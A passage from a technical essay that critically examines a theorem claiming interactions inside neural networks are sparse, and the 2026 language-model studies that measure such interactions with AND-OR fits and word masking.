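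The other two conditions limit the averages. Monotonicity implies that ū(m) is at least ū(1), and setting m′ = 1 in the third condition shows that ū(m) is at most mᵖ · ū(1). These bounds in turn restrict the totals A(k). Ren and colleagues express the size of these totals as roughly n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

The final step turns a total into a count. Suppose a dividend counts as salient if its size is at least τ. Let η be the share of the order-k dividends that survives cancellation, meaning the size of their sum divided by the sum of their sizes. The number of salient dividends of order k is then at most

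|A(k)| / (τ · η)

This bound doesn't depend on the network's architecture, and Ren and colleagues conclude that sparse interactions may be universal among well-trained networks.

### Cancellation

The three conditions are not enough by themselves, because they restrict only averages. Suppose there are ten features, each with a dividend of 1. Every set of two to nine features has a dividend of +½ or −½, with equal numbers of each at every order, except that one pair and one set of eight have a dividend of 0 because there are 45 sets of each size. The positive and negative dividends cancel in the averages, so ū(m) = m. All three conditions hold with M = 9 and p = 1, yet 1,020 of the 1,023 dividends are at least half as large in magnitude as the largest.

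In this example η is zero from order two upwards, so the formula gives no limit. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case and point out that the bound remains useful for large n unless η is exponentially small. In effect, though, this makes limited cancellation a fourth condition, and the hardest to check, because calculating η requires the dividends, while a modest sample of masks is enough to estimate ū(m).

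The exponent has a similar gap. The limit on δ depends on another quantity that can be close to zero, so the theorem sets no fixed ceiling on the number of salient interactions. It also does not limit p, which has to be measured.

### Tests of the conditions on language models

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose ten meaningful words in each sentence as features and left the other words in place. They ran each model on all 1,024 masks and counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest dividend.

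| Model | Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | Salient dividends in those sentences | Salient dividends in the others | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The averages are far below 1,023, so these functions are very different from random ones. Up to ten of the salient dividends in each sentence may be single-word effects, which leaves even fewer interactions. But the number of salient dividends varies a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, almost twice the mean.

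The experiment provides much less evidence about the theorem. The researchers set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excluded only the set of all ten. They reported values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5. At p = 1.5, a single word has to supply, on average, only 3% of the effect of all ten. Monotonicity failed in 10% to 15% of sentences. Those sentences had more salient dividends but were still fairly sparse, which the theorem can't explain.

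The choice of sentences also favoured monotonicity. The researchers dropped sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", or where restoring the ten words raised the model's score by less than a set amount. In every remaining sentence, the average output was therefore higher with all ten words present than with none.

### The measurements from 2026

Three papers from 2026 cite the theorem and measure sparsity in newer language models. They describe the output with both AND and OR terms. An OR term contributes when at least one of its features is present, so it can represent redundancy directly. An OR of ten features has 1,023 Harsanyi dividends, each +1 or −1, but can be written as a single OR term.

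The strongest claim comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They treated the words of multiple-choice questions and their answer options as features, and replaced missing words with a mask token. They report that the strongest 3% or 5% of the terms were enough to match the model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masks with minimal error.

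Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, chose ten meaningful words at random from each prompt and typically found 50 to 150 interactions. They plotted the interaction strengths for 20 prompts per combination of model and dataset, and every curve dropped sharply towards zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, report the same range and a similar drop, also from 20 samples per combination.

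None of the three papers reports testing the theorem's conditions on the models it measured. They do provide direct evidence that short descriptions can work, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of features, the masks and how the terms were fitted.

### How many features, and how many terms

Even a small percentage of the possible terms can be a long list. One example question used by Qin and colleagues has nine words and four one-word options, which gives 13 features, 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible terms. The top 3% is about 490 terms, and the top 5% is about 820, or one for every ten masks. If the share stayed at 3% for 20 features, the list would have about 63,000 terms. Search methods need the number of important terms to stay small as the input grows, and it doesn't if the percentage is constant.

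The largest tenth of a random function's Fourier coefficients, again one for every ten outputs, explains about 44% of its variance just because those coefficients are the largest. The almost perfect match that Qin and colleagues found is far better than that, so it does indicate real structure.

### Fitting AND and OR terms

With n features, there are 2ⁿ outputs to match and about twice as many AND and OR terms to match them with, so many combinations of terms fit exactly, even for a random function. The papers split each output into an AND part and an OR part and adjust the split to minimise the sum of the absolute effects, which favours short lists of terms. For any function, at least half of the terms can be zero. An exact match on every mask is guaranteed, so only a close match from a short list is evidence of sparsity.

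The best split may not be unique either. For two binary features,

x1 + x2 = (x1 AND x2) + (x1 OR x2)

The left side has only two single-feature effects, while the right side has only two interactions. The absolute effects add up to 2 in both cases, so the criterion scores them equally. The same tie occurs whenever two features push the output in the same direction. A listed AND or OR term is therefore not necessarily an interaction as defined at the start.

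This ambiguity may matter for the main finding of Qin and colleagues. They compared the interactions in 50 models under prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Their scores for change ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means that every salient term vanished, appeared or changed sign. They interpret this as instability inside the models, but some of the change could come from the fitting if several splits are almost equally good. Repeating the fit from different starting points on the same prompt would measure how much the fitting contributes.

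The fit also treats small departures from the short list as noise. Each output can move by up to 1% of the total effect of the chosen words in Lou et al. and Zhang et al., and by up to 4% in Ren et al. This is reasonable for an approximation, but a five-way dividend combines 32 outputs, so moving each by 4% can change it by up to 128% of the total effect. Ren et al. applied this correction before reporting that high-order interactions were close to zero, so their plots can't establish that the unadjusted network has none.

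### Leaving the other words in place

The studies use every possible mask of the chosen words, which avoids sampling error, but all the remaining text stays visible. A measured dividend of a set S of chosen words then adds up many dividends of the full text:

measured d(S) = Σ d(S ∪ B), with the sum over every set B of words left in place

If only three members of a 15-way AND are among the chosen words, it looks like a three-way AND. The network's interactions may therefore have high order even when the measured orders are low.

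The number of interactions can shrink in the same way. If we choose ten of the 100 features in the example with 2,000 three-way ANDs and keep the other 90 present, only about 42 of the 1,023 measured dividends are non-zero on average: ten single features, 30 pairs, and one or two triples. A cut-off at 5% of the largest dividend would also remove most of the pairs. The experiment would therefore find few interactions in a function that has 2,000.

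However, a function that was random over the whole text would still look random on any ten words. The experiments therefore make the third kind of density unlikely for the prompts tested, but they provide little evidence about the second.

The first kind could also go undetected. In the earlier example of 4,950 weak pairs, each pair's effect is 2% as strong as that of a single feature when the other features are absent, so a 5% cut-off would remove them all. The 45 pairs among ten features supply only 8% of the output, but the 4,950 pairs among 100 features supply half.

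### Replies and outside evidence

Ren and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. To the objection that p has no upper limit, they reply that they aim to identify conditions that lead to sparsity, not to guarantee it for every network. They agree that parity isn't sparse. When they trained a small network on the parity of ten digits, p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They consider such tasks unusual, because most classifiers still work when part of the input is missing. They also list random noise, periodic functions and ORs over many features as exceptions. They suggest treating a large OR, such as many blue patches that each indicate sky, as a single concept.

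Their defence of the cut-off is less convincing. They argue that most dividends below the threshold are exactly zero, because a sum of 2ᵏ outputs is unlikely to be very small without being zero. But smooth functions routinely produce small dividends, as the exponential example showed. Whether these matter depends on how many there are and whether they cancel.

Cancellation seems to be common. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of language models on the same prompt, the models shared only 2 to 22 interactions, depending on the model, while 58 to 78 belonged to one model alone. The positive and negative effects of the unshared interactions largely offset each other. The researchers regard these interactions as noise-like patterns, which would make most entries on even a short list unreliable. Their ratio combines all orders and both kinds of term, so it isn't the theorem's η, but it suggests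 that the case the theorem handles worst deserves attention.

The evidence comes from overlapping teams. Quanshi Zhang co-authored the theorem and two of the three 2026 papers, and Wen Shen co-authored the theorem and the third paper. The SPEX experiments are a useful check because they come from a different group and masked the whole input. SPEX did well on short film reviews but left about half of the variance unexplained on the longest DROP passages, so results from ten words can't be assumed to hold for several hundred.

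### Density depends on the features

The same computation can be dense with one set of features and sparse with another. Consider

f = (x1 + x2 + … + xₙ)²

Suppose a network outputs the square of the sum of its features, (x₁ + … + xₙ)². Expanding the square gives a product for every pair, so with 100 binary features, all 4,950 pairs have a second difference of 2 in every context. The interaction graph is complete and has no modules. But if we treat the sum s = x₁ + … + xₙ as a single feature, the output is s², which has no interactions because it depends only on s.

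A single hidden unit can have even denser interactions. With ten binary features, ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 5) is zero until six features are present and then rises by 1 for each further feature. It has 386 non-zero dividends, one for every set of six or more features. The dividend of the full set is 70, although the output never exceeds 5. The unit also violates the third condition of the theorem, because no feature has any effect alone. If the sum is treated as a single feature, the function is piecewise linear with one bend.

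For continuous activations, rotating the feature directions can remove every pairwise product from a function made of squares and pairwise products. With 100 features, such a function has 5,050 coefficients. A rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 angles, and the weights of the squares along the new directions add 100 more numbers, which matches the number of coefficients. A standard result of linear algebra guarantees that a suitable rotation exists, so the function can be rewritten as a weighted sum of 100 squares, one along each new direction.

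This doesn't extend to three-way products. A function made of cubic terms in 100 features has 171,700 coefficients, far more than a rotation and 100 weights can reproduce, so a rotation can make some cubic functions additive but not most.

### Changing the features or the training

Changing the features is the most attractive remedy when the network computes a few simple quantities. It gives a shorter description of the same function, which a researcher can check by running the network. But the interactions move inside the features, which then need their own explanation. A feature that adds up 100 words is easy to understand, but a rotated direction that mixes 100 neurons with different weights may not be.

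Changing the features can also fail to make interactions sparse. The graphs from the Local Interaction Basis stayed dense in GPT2-small, and the advantage of SAE features over randomly rotated ones almost disappeared in one setting. Lou and colleagues suggest merging words into phrases or sentences to reduce computation, which lowers the number of possible interactions but hides those inside each merged unit. Ren and colleagues found that interactions between parts of digit images stayed sparse when they enlarged the parts from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels, so sparsity doesn't always depend on the exact size of the units.

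Training for sparse interactions can mean putting a penalty on a crosscoder, which changes only the description of the network, or on the network itself, which changes what it computes. Penalizing the network may be worthwhile for someone building a new model, but the result is not evidence about an existing one.

Ordinary training can also change the number of interactions. Zhang and colleagues followed several language models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on example responses. Early in fine-tuning, for instance within the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions that mostly cancelled one another. Later, new cancelling interactions appeared, often of high order, as the gap between training and test error widened. Stopping early might therefore leave a model that is easier to describe. The study doesn't show that removing these interactions improves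 performance, and its measurements use the same sparse fit as before.

### Describing the bulk statistically

When no short list of interactions exists, a researcher can still measure their overall strength. Lou et al. and Zhang et al. do this by adding up positive and negative effects separately at each order, which requires outputs for every mask. Comparing pairs of similar masks takes less computation.

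Draw a random mask, then make a second one by keeping each feature's state with probability r and tossing a fair coin for it otherwise. Over many such pairs of masks, the correlation between the two outputs is

Σ rᵏ · W(k), with the sum over every order k

where W(k) is the share of the variance at order k in the Fourier expansion. High-order terms fade quickly because a change in any one of their features reverses their sign. For r = ½, an additive function gives 0.5, a three-way AND gives 0.34, and a random function of ten features gives about 0.055. A thousand pairs of masks estimate the correlation to within about 0.03, however many features there are.

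A statistical summary like this shows roughly how much of the variation is high-order, but not which features are responsible. It also can't distinguish a dense function from a sparse one. A ten-way AND has 1,023 non-constant Fourier coefficients of equal size, so its correlation is 0.055, the same as the expected value for a random function, even though the AND has a single dividend and the random function has no short description. The summary is best used to decide whether a search for low-order groups is worth attempting.

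### Why a good pairwise fit can mislead

Dense interactions can also make a network look simpler than it is. Suppose a function of 100 features is a sum of three-way ANDs, each adding 1 to the output. The table shows how much of the function's variance each interaction order explains when every feature is present with probability one half.

| Number of three-way ANDs | Single features | Added by pairs | Left unexplained |
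|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 200, chosen at random | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| 2,000, chosen at random | 96% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| All 161,700 | 98% | 2% | 0.007% |

The more three-way interactions there are, the better a pairwise model fits. When every triple interacts, each pair of features belongs to 98 triples, and about half of the 98 third features are present in any random mask. That number varies little between masks, so the pair behaves almost as if it had a fixed interaction of about 49. Each single feature also looks almost additive, because its interactions average out over pairs of partners in the same way.

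The effect depends on the ANDs having the same sign. If a random half of them subtract 1 instead of adding it, their contributions no longer build up, and the unexplained share stays near 14% for any number of ANDs. Three-way parities never look pairwise under this masking.

With 16 features, the number in Ma and colleagues' experiments, single features and pairs explain all but 0.28% of the variance in a sum of all 560 three-way ANDs. That remainder is smaller than the 0.42% implied by their measurements after allowing for fitting error. Single features alone would leave 12% unexplained, more than the median in any of their main settings, so the sum isn't a realistic model of those networks. But it shows that a remainder below 1% can't establish that the underlying interactions are pairwise.

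Masks that keep few features can reveal the difference. In the function of 161,700 ANDs, every pair has a second difference of 0 and every triple has a dividend of 1 when all other features are absent. Even without testing individual triples, keeping each feature with probability 2% instead of 50% raises the share of variance that pairs can't explain from 0.007% to about 8%.
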